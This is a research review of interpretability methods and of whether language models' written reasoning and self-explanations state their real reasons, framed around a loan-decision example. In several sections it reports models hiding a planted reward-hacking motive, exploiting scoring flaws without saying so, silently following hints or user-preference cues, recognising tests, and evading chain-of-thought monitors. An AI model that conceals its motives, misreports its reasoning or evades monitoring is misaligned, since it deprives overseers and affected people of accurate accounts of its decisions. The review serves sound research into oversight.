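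The effect of another edit is harder to attribute to the mere mention of a word. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, and then a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the verbaliser's text to say that even numbers were penalised, and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activation had less effect. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

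### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator discover a model's motives. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's replies during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because its training data included invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also learned to conceal this motive. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour.

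Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The relative improvement is large, but agents with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

This result is ambiguous evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation and its weights already contained information from the invented documents. It could have mentioned reward models because the activation encoded them, or because it was drawing on that information to guess. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since both lead to the motive, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what produced a particular reply. The result also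 depended on the choice of layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned the model's individual quirks but not reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbaliser often invents details, such as a phrase about "my white jacket" that did not appear in the poem prompt. It made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check them by other methods. Anthropic acknowledges that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text, which anyone can check against the original.

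### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the reconstruction score itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without explaining what it does.

In their example, the verbaliser describes an activation that appears with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The mention of "sorry" helps the reconstructor find the right activation, but the claim about softening bad news may not. If it doesn't, the verbaliser would score just as well by leaving that claim out, or by writing that the model was estimating the reader's social class. A description can therefore be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

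*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this by training two autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false.

| | Started from ordinary summaries | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final fraction of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.68 |
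| Accuracy of claims about the text, before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims about the text, after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although its summaries got nearly everything wrong. Training for reconstruction even made the ordinary autoencoder's summaries less accurate. One likely explanation is that reconstruction depends heavily on the last word of the text, which both kinds of summary usually quoted correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, still scored 0.67.

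The experiment used a much smaller model than Anthropic's and far less data. Claims by Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. But its reconstruction score was only 0.61, lower than either of these two, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy across models as well. The experiment measured claims about the text, whereas Šekrst and Geld worry mainly about claims about what the model is doing, which nobody can check against the text. It would be surprising if those claims were more reliable than claims about the text.

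Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' editing experiments are the best reply, because they test a description by its effect on the model rather than by its score. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but deny that they validate the score. They think the word "mouse" picks out a different state, and that the intervention, not the reconstruction, showed what this state does. That seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would probably not object, since they too treat a description as a hypothesis to test by other means.

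The rhyme experiment also doesn't quite prove that the activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", because pushing a model towards mice might change its rhyme regardless of what it would otherwise have written. Lindsey and colleagues' earlier work on the same couplet provides better evidence. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". A similar intervention at other positions had no effect.

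Šekrst and Geld offer a more modest reading of the reward experiment. The edit may have worked like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised, in which case the activation influenced the choice but need not have been a belief. It could have been a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but a weaker one to the claim that the reward was among the model's reasons, since a consideration can move a system to an output whether or not we call it a belief.

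Šekrst and Geld's objection is most serious where no independent check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but does not say so. The descriptions mentioned testing on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They mentioned it less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Their caution is supported by the two sessions the method flagged out of 50 real coding sessions. In both, the user was discussing how to design tests, so the topic alone seems to have triggered the flag.

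Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by comparing genuine requests that look artificial with tests that look genuine. Šekrst and Geld propose a more general routine. The verbaliser's output should separate statements that identify a state from statements about what the state does. Researchers would then edit a sample of the statements about what it does, check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, and mark the rest as hypotheses. Anyone who uses a description should also know how often its checkable claims are false, and require more testing when more depends on it. Editing takes fairly little work once the reconstructor exists, so this is realistic for an audit, if not for every activation.

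### Several explanations of one network

Intervention is a better test than reconstruction, but more than one explanation may pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each.

They tried the two usual ways of finding a mechanism. One is to look for a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network, and then work out what its units compute. The measure is

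circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree).

The other approach is to start with an algorithm, such as "either input is on, but not both", and look for units that behave like its intermediate steps. If someone changes a step in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network, the two should give the same output.

Neither way produced a unique answer. Many circuits had zero error, and many of these had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also tried just two algorithms for exclusive-or, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. This problem is worse than that of the two exclusive-or networks with identical outputs, because researchers could tell those apart by intervening inside them. Here, several explanations remained even though the researchers could intervene as much as they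 liked inside a single network.

Some of this could happen in a network that contains both of those exclusive-or networks side by side, with all four hidden units feeding one output unit. Either pair of hidden units gets every answer right without the other, so each is a perfect circuit. For the input (0, 1), one unit in each pair is on. A researcher who held these units at 0 one at a time would see no change in the output, because the other unit is enough, and would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The correct explanation mentions both, because each is sufficient to cause the output.

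In a loan network, too, an applicant's debts and her district could each lead to a refusal by a separate route. A bank that found only the debt route could truthfully report that her debts were enough for a refusal, but it could not conclude that her district had played no part. It would mislead her if it implied that paying off her debts would get her the loan.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. If explanations only need to predict what the network will do, or let people control it, several can be acceptable at once. Someone who wants a sense of understanding may insist on a single explanation, which requires stricter criteria than the usual ones. Explanations could also be required to pass several different kinds of test. The pragmatic standard of prediction or control is good enough for telling an applicant "your district affected the decision", but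 one successful circuit cannot establish that "your debts were the only reason", because that claim also covers everything else in the network.

### How much of a network the explanations cover

Published explanations cover only a small part of what happens inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

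In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that most worry safety researchers, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. They list incompleteness as an open problem and false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding as a risk.

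Incomplete explanations are much better at showing that a factor influenced a decision than at ruling it out. If a bank's engineers find a state that represents the applicant's district, change it, and see the refusal turn into an approval, they have strong evidence that the district influenced the decision. If they find no such state, it may still exist in one of the many parts of the network that they cannot interpret. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety, arguing that suspicion should fall only slightly when their methods find no problem. A bank that wants to show that the district made no difference would do better to use matched applications.

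### When a mechanism is a reason

If engineers find the mechanism behind a refusal, it must meet at least two conditions to count as a reason and not merely a cause. Some state in the mechanism must represent a consideration, such as a low income, and that state must influence the output in a way that fits what it represents.

The Texas state meets both conditions reasonably well. Changing it to California produced the capital of California rather than just disrupting the answer. Many other active features fail the second condition or meet it only trivially. During a sum, some features respond to the text being about mathematics and make a number more likely. They help cause the answer "95" but do not favour it over "94". Similarly, the smell of bread drew Sandis's shopper into the bakery but was not her reason for buying a loaf.

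A stricter view would also require that a system be able to report its reasons and use them in further reasoning. People can do this with only a small part of what goes on in their brains, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, starts from that fact. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the Anthropic paper's main finding as a distinct set of states, in a band of a model's middle layers, that the model can report. On the stricter view, the last-digit route in the addition example might be a cause and not a reason, although one wrong answer to one question does not show that the model could never report it.

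The stricter view is a bad rule for a bank, though it may suit philosophers who want to know whether a model reasons as people do. If the district led to the refusal, the applicant has been wronged whether or not the network could have reported it. American law already requires lenders to give their actual reasons, whether a person or a scoring system made the decision.

Some mechanisms are awkward to describe as reasons on any view. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, switch them off. The reply therefore didn't require anything about Batkin to count against answering. A bank's network could likewise refuse loans by default unless something in the application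 suppressed the refusal. Its engineers would then find no state that represented a fault in the applicant, and the most accurate explanation they could give her would be a list of things that would have led to an approval if her application had contained them.

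## 2022 to 2026: Whether written reasoning states the model's reasons

If a bank used a language model to assess loans, an employee could ask it why it refused an applicant, and it would reply in fluent English. The reply would help the applicant only if it was related to what produced the refusal. A fluent reply may therefore not answer the black-box objection, even though the complaint was that a network gives no reasons.

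A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers developed the technique in 2021 and 2022 because it improved results, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they reply. Here, a "self-explanation" is a statement of reasons that a model gives when someone asks for one after it has answered.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) gives an example of reasoning written before the answer. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Asked what percentage of the population has at least four, the model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, then chose that option. Because the model's own text becomes part of its input, this calculation could have led to the choice. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. It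 may still be true, but the "carried the 1" explanation shows that it can be false.

Reasoning written before the answer is not necessarily faithful either. A model's answer may already be determined once it has processed the question, and the model may then write steps that lead to that answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this "chain of thought as rationalisation" and contrasts it with "chain of thought as computation", though the written steps can look identical in both cases.

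### What training rewards

The usual training of a language model does not compare its explanations with its activations. The model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which includes many explanations of how people do things but none of how this model does them. Developers then reward replies that people like. Raters see only the text, so they reward a plausible explanation as much as a faithful one. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers, which favours written steps that help produce them. But this reward barely penalises steps that do nothing, and it gives no credit for disclosing what else influenced the answer.

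Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that training favours explanations that are "lovely" over those that are likely to be true, a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In one of his two experiments, models could observe little of what caused their results. They were better at choosing actions that worked than at explaining why those actions worked, by 31 percentage points. The models were explaining why an action works, not why they chose it, so the result bears only indirectly on whether written reasoning states a model's reasons.

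There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers makes models more likely to state their reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention cues that influence them, and suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may be the cause. But the same kind of reward can teach a model to exploit a flaw in its scoring. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when Chen and colleagues studied this in 2025, the models mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Davies and Bearman warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

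### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The models' answers to new questions tended to follow this pattern, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern. The study established that a chain of thought can be unfaithful, but left open whether any chain of thought is faithful.

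Lanham and colleagues studied that question by changing a model's written reasoning in four ways. The model had 175 billion parameters, and they tested it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Change to the reasoning | Result that would count against faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Cut it off after a given sentence and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the missing steps made no difference |
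| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring its own steps |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy still improves, so the benefit came from extra computation and not from the words |
| Reword it | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss |

In the television example, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning. On other questions, the reasoning made almost no difference. The scores below are 0 if no cut or mistake changes the answer, and rise as more answers change.

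| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets where it had the least effect. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no improvement and rewording it did little harm, which is good evidence that this model was not using its text to hide calculations. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large one. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can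 often answer confidently without its steps, and so relies on them less.

These tests measure whether a model uses its written reasoning, which is not quite the same as whether that reasoning is true. A loan officer might see at a glance that an applicant's debts are too high, decide to refuse the loan, and then write a note about the debts. Tearing up the note would not change the decision, but the note would still give the correct reason. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful when written after the conclusion and unfaithful when written before it. They also had no independent way to find out what the model was doing internally.

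Later work has refined the method. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting models' reasoning changed their answers much more often when the models split a question into smaller ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting individual steps at different positions while tracking the model's internal states, which should show where in a long chain the steps have the most influence.

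### A hint test with invented numbers

Cutting the reasoning short cannot reveal an influence that the reasoning never mentioned. For that, researchers plant an influence themselves, usually a hint that points to one of the options:

1. Ask the model each question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
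4. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, a hint changes 40 of its answers, and the chains of thought for 10 of those 40 mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%.

This figure leaves out a good deal. It ignores the 60 questions on which the answer didn't switch, although the hint may have made the model more or less confident in some of them. It also hides how often the model is influenced without mentioning it. Here that happened on 30 of 100 questions. A second model that switched on 4 questions and mentioned the hint once would have the same 25% rate, but only 3 silent cases. For this reason Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, also calculate

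silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it),

which is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 for the first model and 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 for the second.

Some answers may also have switched by chance. If 4 of the 40 would have changed to the same option without any hint, the model was right not to mention the hint in those cases. If all 4 were among the answers that didn't mention the hint, excluding them would make the mention rate 10/36, or 28%. A model may also mention a hint without saying whether it affected the answer. For example, it may write that a professor favours option B and then argue for B from chemistry.

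### What the hint tests found

Chen and colleagues ran tests like this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

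DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and scored 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated between the studies. The percentage therefore depends as much on the test as on the model. Young's data show this more clearly, because he scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, he searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

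| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

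The professor's opinion ranks second from last under one scoring method and first under the other. This is probably because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but much less often wrote that they were relying on him. An acknowledgement rate is therefore unclear unless the writer quoting it specifies which of the two it measures.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final reply, which is often all a user sees. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just have learned to keep final replies short and on topic. Either way, an applicant who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

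### Models released in 2026

Gema and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Their cues were signs of what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicates that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in what a software tool returns, such as a batch of emails. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model must infer them.

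Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so a mention alone was not enough. All 15 models did this less often when the sign of the preference came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent influence, as a share of all counted cases, was 3 to 21 points higher for tools.

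Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in silent influence for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because silent influence rose for cues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

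These figures may overstate concealment. Each scenario had two sides, so a model unaffected by the user's preference could still have matched it by chance and would have had no influence to report. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model did not take a side without a cue, which reduces the problem but does not rule out coincidence. If emails influence models less than messages do, more of the matches in the email condition would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

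The result still matters for a bank, because a loan assistant would probably get most of its information from files and databases. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and look for tailored answers. Its AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia study, was 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

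### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Hint tests are artificial, and a critic could say they catch models only in situations built to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and looked for models that kept giving the same answer to both.

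Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. One reply gave the correct reason, that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked the reverse, whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the model also answered no 126 times out of 200. The reason it gave this time was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable by itself, so a reader would need to see both to notice that the standard had changed.

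Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured yes or no across the whole group of questions the pair came from, and its errors favoured the same answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
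| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better, and the 0.04% rate represents only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for only one kind of influence, a bias towards answering yes or no, so these low rates do not contradict the hint tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly. A model without that bias would score close to zero even if its written reasoning left out many other influences.

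The lean towards "no" resembles the effect of position on shoppers' choice of stockings, which the shoppers didn't mention either. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order of a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but based on different facts. But they found that a model sometimes kept its facts for one version and altered them for the other, and that its internal states partly encoded the lean before it began to write. These findings make rationalisation more likely, though a better test would be to change the encoded lean and see whether the conclusion changes.

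### Explanations requested afterwards

A chain of thought may influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on misaligned reasoning and then produce explanations that look aligned.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own state are semantically invariant, meaning that they stay the same when only the wording around the model changes. He asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that, without their being told, rejected every attempt with a new error. Each model had to rate its strain from 1 to 7 with every action. It could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state, but the tool only returned a message that the reset was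 complete.

The models never completed the task, but they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average after using the tool. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the others. Models may have used the tool when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway, so Szeider gave other runs a tool that only checked the system's status. Ratings fell less after models used the status tool, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratings didn't fall at all.

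Szeider points out that this does not prove the reports false. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less, and the tool's description may likewise have changed something in the model that the rating reflected. In a follow-up experiment, he told the models to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Ratings by Gemini and Grok still fell by more than a point, although every submission had failed. The placebo defence is much weaker here, because the models were supposed to report a plain fact about the task. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge.

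The experiment suggests that what a model writes about itself can follow from what the surrounding text leads a reader to expect. Nisbett and Wilson thought people arrive at many of their explanations in the same way. The experiment doesn't directly show that models misreport their reasons, because strain is not a reason for an answer.

### Leaving something out and saying something false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation happens in many parts at once, so any short account in words has to omit most of it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When Zaman and Srivastava let models generate more text, the rate at which the models mentioned the hint rose to as much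 as 90% in some settings.

They also found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In the invented test, a hint towards option B might lead a model to write about the evidence for B and neglect the rest, and then to choose B because of what it wrote. Each written step could still be true. This is like the defence of the shopper who chose stockings for their weave.

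The distinction is sound, so the 30 silent cases in the invented test can't be counted as false explanations without checking each one. If the model wrote "B, because of the boiling point", a researcher can remove the boiling point from the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the explanation was true but incomplete; otherwise, the boiling point probably didn't affect the answer.

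However, an omission can harm a rejected applicant as much as a falsehood can. If the bank truthfully cites her debts but leaves out that her district also counted against her, she won't know she has grounds for a complaint. Whether an omission matters depends on what the listener would do with the missing fact, and no measure of faithfulness can determine that in general.

Others reply, correctly, that people omit influences too. In the choice blindness experiments, people even defended choices they had never made. But this doesn't make a model's explanations more informative. The shoppers are also an imperfect comparison, because they had probably never thought of position as an influence. A hint is a sentence in the model's prompt, more like a colleague's remark to a loan officer. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and hints, and score their explanations by the same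 rules.

### Tasks that need written steps

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought applies to problems too hard for a model to solve without writing out steps. If the model solves such a problem, the steps it wrote must contain something it needed, and a reader should be able to see what that was unless the model has encoded it. Scott Emmons and colleagues gave the conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

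The older results fit this well. Without reasoning, Lanham and colleagues' model did worst on the algebra problems, scoring 28%, not far above the 20% that guessing among five options would give. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning also changed the most answers on these problems. Researchers can test for encoded reasoning by rewording the steps, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, conceals reasoning inside ordinary text.

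The argument applies only when a model needs written steps, which is less often than it may seem. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that prompting models to reason in writing helped substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. A model may need no written steps to refuse a loan. More importantly, even a model that needs ten lines of algebra to find the right answer may need none to copy a professor's suggested answer, and a model may not need written steps to hold an applicant's district against her. The influences people most want disclosed are often this simple, so the need for written steps does not make the model disclose them.

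The range of tasks that need written steps is also shrinking. OpenAI wrote in its documentation, quoted by Davies and Bearman, that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported that the model is substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. Claims about what a model needs to write therefore have to be checked again for each new model, by making it answer without written reasoning and measuring how much worse it does.

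### How far to trust a written reason

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but recommends still using it for communication and monitoring. The evidence supports both positions. No result so far justifies treating a model's written reasoning as a complete account of its reasons. But changing the written steps does change the answer, at least on hard problems, so the steps are not merely decorative there.

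Written reasoning doesn't have to be as reliable for monitoring as it does for explanation. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents took part in a hacking incident that affected the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI has said that a system reading their chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. An investigator who finds an incriminating sentence can treat it as a lead and check it, even if most of the reasoning is unreliable. An innocent-looking chain of thought is much less informative, because a model can be influenced by something it doesn't write down.

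The same asymmetry applies to the loan. If the model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, the bank can test that claim by changing the debts on her application. Mayne and colleagues have found that models' explanations of their own decisions help predict what the models will do. If the model does not mention her district, the bank has learned very little about whether the district affected the decision, and still needs to compare applications that differ only in district.

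## 2024 to 2026: Whether a model knows its own reasons better than an outsider does

A language model's explanation can help people predict what the model will do even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. An auditor who had read the same loan applications and the model's decisions might have written an equally good explanation. The black-box objection assumes that people know their own reasons better than such an auditor could, so a fair comparison of people and models has to test whether models also know their own reasons better.

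Researchers can find out with the observer control, which Nisbett and Wilson used on people in 1977 and Morris and colleagues revived in 2025:

self-advantage = model's accuracy about itself − accuracy of an informed outsider.

Suppose a model correctly predicts 80 of its next 100 loan decisions, and an outsider with the same record of past decisions predicts 78. The model's advantage is only 2 percentage points, and its score of 80 mostly shows that the decisions are easy to predict. The result also depends on the outsider, because almost any model will beat an outsider who knows very little about the model.

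A model might know what it will output, what internal state it is in, or why it gave an output. For example, it could correctly predict that it would refuse an applicant and correctly report that its activations represent her district, but be wrong about why it refused her. Only knowledge of why it gave an output would directly answer the objection. Researchers have more often tested the first two kinds of knowledge, probably because they are easier to score.

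### Predicting its own outputs

The best-known positive result on outputs comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u". The experiment worked as follows:

1. Record a model's answers to many questions.
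2. Train the model to answer hypothetical questions about those answers, such as what the second character would be or whether the number would be even.
3. Train a second model on the same facts about the first.
4. Ask both models about the first model's answers to new sets of questions, without letting them write out any reasoning.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
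|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable. More training did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of hypothetical questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it had not just memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

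Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. It may work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the output was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also mean that the ability reveals little about the model's reasons. Someone who imagines a job offer and realises she would turn it down has learned her answer, but may still not know what put her off.

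One of their tests came closer to measuring whether a model knows its own reasons. They asked Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, which gives it an advantage unrelated to introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that Binder and colleagues did not control for this. Song and colleagues tested 21 models with public weights, including some that differed only in their random starting point.

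Their main test was about grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they could measure which of two sentences it preferred without asking it:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

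On the 294 sentence pairs that the models disagreed about, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. More similar models predicted each other somewhat better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The models did well on the grammar questions, so they had not simply misunderstood them. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text.

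The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. But Binder and colleagues never used a nearly identical model as the outsider, and such a model might have predicted the original's behavior as well as the original did.

That result would count against privileged access in the strict sense. It would matter less to a bank, which would still learn something from the model that its auditors could not easily learn from a record of decisions.

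### A causal criterion, and a stricter one

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) defines introspection without requiring a comparison between the model and an outsider. Under this definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

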